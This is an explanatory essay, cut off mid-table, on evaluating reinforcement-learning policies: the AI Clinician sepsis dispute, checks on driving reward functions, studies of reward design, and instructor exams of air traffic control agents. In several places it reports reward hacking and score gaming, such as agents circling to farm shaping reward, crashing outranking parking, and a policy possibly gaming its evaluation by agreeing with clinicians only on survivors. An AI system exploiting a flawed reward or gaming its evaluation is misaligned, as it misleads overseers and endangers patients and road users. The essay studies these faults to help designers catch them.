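The most serious of these errors is *confounding*, in which something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often. In the invented example below, a drug saves lives among both less sick and sicker patients, but doctors give it mostly to the sicker ones.

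| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Sicker | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If the records don't show which patients were sicker, an algorithm has only the bottom row to learn from, and it learns to withhold the drug. More records of the same kind would not help. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they look at when they choose a treatment.

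In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed a warning sign in the AI Clinician's own results. A policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the clinicians did in most of the 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same with one of their estimators.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that a no-drug policy matches only the records of patients who needed no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argue that this can't account for the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. This shows that it did not simply learn to do nothing, but the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been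 atypical, as the 25 patients in the earlier study were.

Jeter and colleagues also suspect a form of gaming, in which a policy could agree with clinicians about patients who will probably live and disagree about those who will probably die, so that most of the deaths are left out of its score. Importance sampling corrects for this only if some of the sickest patients received the treatment the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues answer that records in which the clinicians and the policy disagree are left out whichever was right, and that nothing indicates a preference for the least sick patients. They add that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But decisions come in sequence, and at a rate of 5%, two in a row would match in only one record out of 400.

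The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation is even weaker evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose for their own policy and got the same U shape, with its lowest point at zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Patients on large doses are sicker, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will produce such a curve. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in their own graph. It averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

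### Survival or blood pressure

The choice of reward was also in dispute. Jeter and colleagues object that rewarding only 90-day survival does not teach the agent that low blood pressure calls for treatment. When they rebuilt the system, its policy recommended no treatment for one patient during many hours when blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that the rebuilt system's advice shows nothing about the original, because the rebuilt system used 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. They add that this patient's doctors themselves tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. Both points are fair, but neither paper shows how the original AI Clinician would have treated the patient.

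Komorowski and colleagues have the stronger argument for rewarding survival rather than blood pressure. Blood pressure is a proxy, and they cite trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but did not improve survival or even reduced it. An agent rewarded only for blood pressure could learn to overdose patients with vasopressors. The drawback of rewarding survival is that the agent receives a single score after a dozen or more decisions, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

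The four-hour blocks are harder to defend. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary may then show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

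### The same data, different advice

Small technical choices can change what a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy on 100 clusters of patient measurements, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices on average. When they used 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Picking at random from 25 actions would give about 4% agreement.

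Three members of the AI Clinician team, including Komorowski, also worked on that study, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician. They ran a related check on their own system, keeping its policy fixed and using 500 different clusterings to re-estimate what clinicians do. For 66.4% of the clusterings, the AI Clinician's lower confidence bound was above the clinicians' upper bound. For the rest, the data did not clearly separate the two.

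Scoring a policy inside a learned simulator gives steadier estimates, but they may be far too high. Gottesman and colleagues got an estimate of about 70 this way, even though a score of 50 would mean that nobody died. In support of their own simulator, Komorowski and colleagues report that 22.47% of its 2.5 million virtual patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. But the virtual patients received the treatments that clinicians usually give, so the test does not cover cases where the AI Clinician chooses differently.

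### What clinicians can check

Clinicians can find some of these faults by reading the policy's recommendations, starting with those for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no data on what happens without treatment, the algorithm rated an option doctors rarely try as potentially better. In another experiment, the agent could only decide when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it did so much more often than clinicians. It had identified patients who needed help, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

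A clinician can also compare the recommended doses with normal practice and look for abrupt changes. The AI Clinician assigns a dose to each of its 750 patient states, so the recommended vasopressor dose could in principle jump from zero to the highest level when a patient moves from one state to another. A doctor would notice such a jump, but it may not affect a score based on survival.

Expert review can't establish whether an unfamiliar dose would save lives, because a doctor sees what happened to a patient on the dose given but can't see what would have happened on another. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment advice from AI, calls the effect of treatments on individual sepsis patients "largely unknowable".

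Experts can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Jeter and colleagues warn that the AI Clinician may give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which they say all doctors would consider harmful. Komorowski and colleagues see earlier, low-dose vasopressors as a possible improvement, because large volumes of fluid also do harm. They cite a randomised trial in which early treatment controlled shock more often. Reading the policy's recommendations more closely would not settle the disagreement.

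### Good on average, worse in hard cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared a score from past records with expert judgement. Their system finds the 100 most similar cases in the records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On 6,928 held-out patients, weighted importance sampling estimated the system's value at 2.97 points above the clinicians'. Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the estimate was 2.98 points below the clinicians'. This lower score could be due to chance, but the drop from simpler to more complex cases was statistically significant.

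The researchers then wrote up six complex cases from real records and had five experienced intensive-care doctors rate every treatment option without seeing the system's advice. A choice counted as optimal if the panel gave it their top rating for that case. Finally, 228 other doctors chose treatments, sometimes unaided and sometimes with one of three kinds of advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices by doctors | If they had always followed the advice |
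|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A system that scored better than clinicians on past records gave advice that the panel rated well below doctors' unaided choices. The six cases were hard, so this doesn't contradict the system's better average score, but doctors are most likely to want advice on hard cases.

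Doctors who saw a single recommendation got much higher ratings from the panel than the recommendation itself, often by choosing a treatment close to it. They may also have outscored unaided doctors, but that difference was not statistically significant. The panel's ratings are a proxy for survival too.

### Starting vasopressin earlier

More recent work addresses narrower decisions. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already on norepinephrine. Its reward combines survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure and lactate, the kind of signal that Jeter and colleagues had found missing.

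In records of 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals that had not supplied training data, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The policy would also have started vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min, against 0.37 when doctors started it). Patients whose treatment was similar to what the policy recommended had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

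The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, and doctors gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of all patients never received the drug but would have under the policy. Estimates of how those patients would have fared have to come from patients who did get it, whose doctors presumably had reasons for giving it. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for confounding. For example, they calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result, and they tested their method on an outcome the treatment should not affect, whether death fell in an odd or an even time block. Such checks can reveal confounding but can't rule it out.

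*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, compares the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs. The trials' pooled relative risk of death is 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide finds the OVISS benefit larger than expected and advises caution, though it adds that better timing might explain the difference. About 41% of the OVISS patients died, and at that rate 19% lower odds correspond to a relative risk of roughly 0.88. That is just inside the trials' interval, so the two results are closer than they look.

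Other observational work puts less weight on timing. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a Society of Critical Care Medicine commentary on a 2025 study, concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit. According to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, neither major randomised trial of adding vasopressin was conclusive, and the dose at which guidelines suggest adding it comes from expert practice. A doctor who checks the OVISS policy against the guidelines is therefore comparing it with expert practice.

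### No demonstrated benefit to patients

Nobody has yet shown that patients live longer when clinicians follow a policy learned from records. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device and needed prospective testing. Seven years later, Sivaraman and colleagues report that existing evaluations have either studied such advice on its own or measured whether clinicians accept it. Their own experiment used written cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* also used written cases, to test how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's suggested doses. The OVISS team plans to introduce its model in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for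 sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A randomised trial called VASSPR addresses part of the question. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a design in which whole hospitals follow one of two strategies and later switch. In one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. In the other, they wait until 0.4. Better survival with the lower threshold would support the general direction of the OVISS advice. But both strategies use a fixed threshold, so the trial cannot show whether a learned policy that picks the moment for each patient would do better than a simple rule.

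## Comparing a reward function with people's rankings

Doctors who read a policy's treatment recommendations are checking a trained agent. People can find some faults before training by checking the reward function itself. For a self-driving car, they describe a few possible drives, decide which are better, and calculate whether those get higher returns.

Knox and colleagues did this for 19 publications on RL for driving and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so the researchers wrote to the other nine teams for the missing details.

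### Eight checks

They propose eight checks for a reward function.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result. | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. |
| 2. Wrong ranking | Two drives get returns in the opposite order from people's ranking. | A drive that ends in a crash gets a higher return than staying parked. |
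| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Driving gets the higher expected return at a crash risk people would refuse. | The car sets out even though it crashes on one trip in four. |
| 4. Learnable loophole | A trained agent repeats bad behaviour that raises its return. | The car drives in circles to collect the reward for progress again and again. |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward ignores something people care about. | Without a comfort term, the car brakes and accelerates sharply. |
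| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome. | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent. |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until one particular agent performs well. | The designer raises the reward for speed whenever the trained car seems slow. |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication omits part of the problem. | Readers can't tell whether a car can go on collecting reward after a collision. |

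A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing one of checks 5 to 8 is a warning. Only the loophole check requires watching a trained agent.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, found similar faults. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort. Many others gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a scrape at low speed or hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

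### A crash or a parked car

People find it hard to give a drive a number, but they can often say easily which of two drives is better. If they prefer drive B to drive A, the reward function should agree:

G(B) > G(A)

G is a drive's return. If G ranks even one pair of drives in the opposite order from people, the reward function is flawed, and the flaw is probably serious if people strongly prefer one drive to the other.

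Knox and colleagues compared two cases that leave little room for dispute over which is better. In one, the car drives correctly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. They presumed, without surveying anyone, that people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. That presumption is weaker for one of the seven, which was written for a racing video game.

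The table shows the estimated returns for six of the nine.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town route, CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town route, reward for speed and position (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town route, with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
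| Turn at an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Knox and colleagues report −515.71 for the crash in the crowd task, apparently by mistake. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which is the figure their later calculation requires.

CARLA's original reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 when the car is completely out of its lane and at most 0.00002 for damage, which is less than the reward for one millimetre of progress. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and then swerves out of its lane into a crash gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501.

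These estimates depend on assumptions, such as a route of one kilometre for most of the town tasks. Route length matters when the reward increases with each metre driven, because the reward for a long enough drive exceeds any fixed penalty. If CARLA's reward had subtracted 600 for a collision, a crash after 500 metres would have ranked below the parked car, but a crash after 700 metres would have ranked above it.

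A penalty for elapsed time can also make crashing score better than waiting. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a crash, so a car that waits for 200 seconds loses as much as one that crashes. Episodes in that task lasted 60 seconds at most, so waiting could never lose as much as a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the general case, in which a car stuck behind an obstacle gets a higher return by driving into it than by continuing to wait.

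People's rankings can reveal faults in a reward function that are unrelated to crashes. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest in advance. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second service, but a reward for the share of the route completed scores the two equally because both average 50%.

### The break-even crash risk

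The intersection and crowd rewards do rank the parked car above a certain crash. To test them further, Knox and colleagues calculated how likely a crash has to be before parking gets the higher expected return. If p is the probability of arriving, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(arriving) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives +100 for arriving, −200 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking have the same expected return when 100p − 200(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 2/3, so an agent that arrives more than two times in three gets a higher expected return by driving. At p = 2/3, it completes an average of two trips per crash. If each crash happens halfway along the route, the car covers 2.5 route lengths per crash, or 25 km on 10 km routes.

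If parking returns 0, driving breaks even when the number of arrivals per crash equals the crash penalty divided by the reward for arriving. A penalty twice as large as the reward therefore requires only two arrivals per crash, though it may look strict to a designer who hasn't done this calculation. With a reward of 100 for arriving, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000 to require 1,000 arrivals per crash. *Dreaming Across Towns* gives 200 for arriving and −500 for a collision. If its other terms are ignored, driving scores higher than parking once the car arrives more than five times in seven.

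For the intersection reward, p is 0.835, which means about five successful turns per crash. Each turn covers about 20 metres, so the car would drive 0.11 km per crash. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962 and the car would drive 1.02 km per crash.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. They took drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied their crash rate by 37 to estimate their rate when legally drunk. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the crowd reward, driving would be worthwhile for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

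The comparison is rough because police reports miss many small collisions, and a kilometre through a crowd is more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. The estimate for drunk teenagers also combines figures from two separate studies. But these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

One practical reason to keep crash penalties low is that a high penalty can stop a beginner from learning to drive. A beginner that arrives on 99 trips out of 100 would be doing well, but with +100 for arriving and −100,000 for a crash, its average return would be −901, so it would learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes the checks.

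Someone still has to choose the true value. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $20, it would take 580,000 completed trips to offset one death, ignoring all other costs.

### How shaping changes the best behaviour

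Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward for intermediate steps, which led the boat in CoastRunners to circle a lagoon. It is common in research on autonomous driving, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Designers rewarded overtaking and keeping a distance from other vehicles, and penalised leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel and having the turn signal on.

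Suppose a car earns 10 points for arriving, and a designer adds 1 point each time it passes a checkpoint. A direct drive past three checkpoints now earns 13 points. A car that circles a block and passes one checkpoint 20 times earns 20 without ever arriving, so circling is now the higher-scoring behaviour. The change may be less obvious in practice. In the racing game, one team rewarded its agent for staying near the centre of the track and reported that this kept the car off the best path. Shaping can also make an agent learn faster, which hides the drop in the best performance the agent can reach.

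In a reward function, a penalty for using fuel differs from a penalty for changing lanes because people care about fuel. The fuel penalty could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if it has the right weight, the car will trade safety for fuel only where people would accept the trade. People don't value fewer lane changes in themselves, so an agent that gives up safety to avoid changing lanes gains nothing that anyone wants.

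Designers can shape a reward without changing the ranking. They assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and whenever the car moves from s to s′ they add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the checkpoint example, Φ could be the number of checkpoints between the start of the route and the car's position. Ignoring the discount, the car gains 1 for passing a checkpoint and loses 1 when it comes back round, so circling earns nothing. Over a drive that never ends, each later potential is added once and subtracted once, and the extra reward comes to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. All drives from the same start therefore shift by the same amount. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the behaviours share the same distribution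 of starting situations.

Of the publications that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave any guarantee that it was safe.

### Trial and error

Designers often choose reward weights by training an agent, watching it, changing the weights and training again. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report the same for 92% of the 24 RL practitioners they surveyed.

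They then observed 30 people designing a reward. The participants came from four American research universities and had all studied or used RL. Most were students, including 17 PhD students and 7 undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

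Booth and colleagues called a reward function valid if the best policy for it scored as well as the best policy for the true score, wherever the food and water were. By this standard, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted an invalid one. Nearly all 30 (97%) had shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Most participants (83%) chose the values by asking how good each condition was at a single moment. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy for this reward is to drink forever, although the values look sensible. An agent can keep collecting 0.3 by standing at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food and back risks many steps at −1. Comparing whole episodes would have exposed the fault, because an agent that only drinks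 gets a positive return but a score of zero.

A reward function can also be *overfitted*, meaning it works well with one learning algorithm or group of settings and badly with others. Booth and colleagues tested for this using the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts. They trained new agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward function did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. With the algorithm DDQN, one participant's discarded reward function gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while the submitted one gave 1,031.

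The test does not check whether the submitted reward function was better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly. A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the scores of the agents trained on them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.07, so a reward function's rank with one discount factor barely predicted its rank with the other.

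The percentages may not apply to professional driving teams, but those teams have to balance more than four values and usually have no true score to check against.

### Measuring agreement

The ranking check shows that a reward function has a fault but gives no measure of how often it disagrees with people. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks several behaviours, and software ranks the same ones by return. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, the coefficient is

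(C − D) / (C + D)

It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In the driving example, a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth policy drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time, for an expected return of 4. The reward function ranks this policy above the parked car, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because the coefficient gives every pair equal weight, it can look fairly good even though the one wrong pair determines whether an unsafe car should drive. People therefore still need to look at which pairs disagree.

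Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 RL practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking they received came from the task's own score. The study therefore shows that a correct ranking helps designers, but it does not show that human experts can provide one.

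A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the judgements of one of its researchers, who compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of the lander's reward function. All of them saw the returns for a sample of the pairs, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

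The difference was statistically significant, but one person can change the result in groups this small. The standard error for the group of five was 0.20, the same as one perfect result and four complete failures would produce. The task was also still laborious. Participants who saw the coefficient changed the weights 44 times on average. The researchers then trained reward models directly from people's comparisons.

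*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing how the trained agents behave. One system, CARD, keeps records of earlier attempts and checks whether a new reward function ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. This check can screen out a bad reward function before any agent trains on it. In the comparison, CARD did not consistently outperform the other systems.

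### Behaviour nobody thought to compare

All these checks cover only the behaviour someone has included in the comparison. To find the fault in Pan and colleagues' reward for average motorway speed, a reviewer would have had to think of including a car that blocks the on-ramp.

A reward function can also be sound in one situation and faulty in another. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of the submitted reward functions were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and the agent later meets others, such as new types of terrain. They propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

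People can improve coverage by ranking a more varied set of behaviours. Muslimani and colleagues collected behaviours from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, the coefficient calculated from 12 examples closely tracked the one calculated from 1,200. But Hungry Thirsty is a grid of only 16 squares, and a driver in a town can make many more kinds of mistake.

Software can also search for the situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes driving environments likely to expose a fault in the reward, so that the designer can revise it. The method led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked most difficult. In one useful environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the reward led the agent to crash. A designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have passed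 over this environment.

The designers in that experiment were simulated, and their corrections came from a known true reward. A real designer would have to notice what was wrong in each proposed scenario, which can be difficult even on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for tasks that involved assisting a patient. Contact force is hard to see, so people ranking such behaviour would need the force readings as well as the video.

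## How experts examined air traffic control agents

Rankings and video ratings depend on the judgment of the people who make them. In air traffic control, college instructors are trained to watch beginners direct simulated traffic and decide whether they are competent. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had such instructors examine two computer agents. The instructors failed both agents on safety, even though both had kept every aircraft at the required distance from the others.

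An air traffic controller manages a block of airspace called a sector. The controller gives pilots instructions, called clearances, to turn, climb or descend, and hands each aircraft over to the next sector at an agreed level. Software predicts flight paths and points out conflicts, but it does not suggest how to resolve them. Carvell and colleagues write that researchers have worked on automating these decisions for more than fifty years, yet no such system is in operation. They blame this largely on research that simplifies the job to suit a particular technique.

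The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The partners built BluebirdDT, a simulator of UK airspace in which agents can direct traffic.

### An exam for trainees, adapted for machines

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic. Alongside classroom lessons, they control about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector named Medway, speaking by radio to someone who plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on six competencies. Safety means keeping aircraft apart using methods that leave a margin for error. Controlling means giving skilful instructions, such as accurate headings and well-timed climbs. Planning means seeing conflicts early, and coordination means handing aircraft over as agreed with neighbouring sectors. The other two are radio communication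 and human factors, such as how a trainee copes with mistakes.

UK regulations set the learning objectives for trainees, and an internal NATS index assigns each objective to a lesson or a test. Instructors test 39 of these objectives in practical exercises. Over a year, the Bluebird team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to turn the objectives into an exam for agents, called Machine Basic Training. They dropped human factors and nearly all of communication, because agents send their clearances through software rather than by voice.

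The published list of detailed criteria has 39 entries fully in scope, three partly in scope and 22 out of scope. For example, agents don't have to resolve a conflict by negotiating with a neighbouring sector, and developers may switch off the wind. In those respects the exam is easier than the one trainees take, which is only an early stage of a controller's training.

Agents can run the 30 or so practice exercises at will but, like trainees, cannot see the exam exercises in advance. The exam consists of three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each simulation and writes a report that grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, with reasons. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and declares each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent passes only if all are satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark.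 A small, isolated error is unlikely to cause a fail, but repeated errors or a flawed technique may.

### Hawk and Falcon

The first candidate, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, instructors' comments on practice exercises, and training materials. They arranged these rules in a decision tree. One set keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their paths and the time they spend below cruising level. Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, according to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026).

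The second candidate, Falcon, is a numerical optimiser. It represents each flight through the sector as a series of points, each with a level. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the points and levels in search of the most efficient plan that keeps the aircraft apart and gets them to their agreed exits.

Neither of the two agents examined was trained by reinforcement learning. NATS says the project aims for agents that "have learnt about real-world air traffic scenarios", but neither agent fits that description.

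Falcon's results can still show what experts think of behaviour that comes from optimising a formula. If the formula leaves out something instructors care about, nothing in the optimisation leads Falcon to provide it. But Falcon works out a plan for the current traffic, whereas an RL agent applies a policy learned over millions of simulated steps. The trial therefore can't show whether a learned policy would exploit a fault in the simulator, rely on a shortcut or fail in unfamiliar traffic. Hawk, the rule-based agent, failed on safety for much the same reason as Falcon, so optimisation alone cannot explain the failure.

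### Keeping separation and ensuring it

In the Basic course, two aircraft are separated if they are at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. If neither is true, controllers call it a loss of separation.

Suppose aircraft A is cruising at 30,000 feet and aircraft B is flying straight towards it at 28,000 feet. Each covers 8 miles a minute, so the gap closes at 16 miles a minute. B needs to climb to 32,000 feet, which takes it through A's level. When the aircraft are 45 miles apart, an agent clears B to climb all the way.

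B has 150 seconds to climb to 31,000 feet, which is 1,000 feet above A, before the distance between them falls to 5 miles. The agent predicts that the pilot will start at once and climb at 2,000 feet a minute. The table shows what happens if the pilot is slower.

| Pilot's response | Time until B is 1,000 feet above A | Distance between them then |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at once, climbs at 2,000 feet a minute | 90 seconds | 21 miles |
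| Starts 30 seconds late, climbs at 2,000 feet a minute | 120 seconds | 13 miles |
| Starts 30 seconds late, climbs at 1,500 feet a minute | 150 seconds | 5 miles |
| Starts 45 seconds late, climbs at 1,500 feet a minute | 165 seconds | 1 mile |

The agent gives the same clearance in every case. The aircraft stay separated in the first three, but in the last they lose separation 150 seconds after the clearance, when B is only 625 feet above A and the two are still closing. If the simulated pilot responds promptly, the count of losses is zero, and nobody looking at it would suspect a problem.

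Trainees learn a different approach, such as first clearing B to 29,000 feet, 1,000 feet below A, and letting it climb further once the two have passed and are 5 miles apart again. If the pilot responds late or climbs slowly, B stays lower for longer. If the radio fails, B levels off at 29,000 feet and passes underneath A. The controller has *ensured* separation because separation no longer depends on a prompt response or a second instruction.

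The stepped climb gets B to 32,000 feet about two and a half minutes later than the direct one. Neither climb leads to a loss of separation as long as pilots respond promptly, so an agent scored on losses of separation and efficiency would choose the direct climb.

Wind can narrow a horizontal gap in the same way. Suppose one aircraft is on a fixed heading that should take it past another at a distance of 6 miles, while the second corrects for wind and stays on its route. If the crosswind is 30 knots stronger than forecast and blows towards the second aircraft, the first drifts half a mile closer every minute. After just over two minutes, the gap is below 5 miles.

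The assessors distinguished between maintaining separation and ensuring it. Falcon did not lose separation in any exercise, but its assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but its assessor counted six failures to ensure it. The assessor also noted one unsafe clearance with "retrospective headings", which presumably means that Hawk steered the aircraft apart only after giving the clearance that made this necessary.

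A fast agent could check B's climb every few seconds and, if the pilot had not started, cancel the clearance and hold B at a safe level. The direct climb would then be less risky than it looks in the table. But this depends on a second instruction reaching a crew that has just been slow to act on the first.

The strength of this defence also depends on the agent's job. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) write in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that it remains unspecified how agents may be deployed. They say an agent could control the sector while a person supervises, or recommend clearances to a person who controls it. A supervisor would have more time to step in if the aircraft were already on clearances that are safe without any follow-up.

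Carvell and colleagues say that a plan should be safe whatever the weather, the pilot's response time or "any other relevant source of uncertainty". This standard is hard to turn into a formula because the assessor has to decide how late a pilot might respond and how far the wind might change, and must largely judge which other sources of uncertainty are relevant.

### The grades, and how Hawk changed

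Both agents sat the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk sat it again in August.

| Agent and exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
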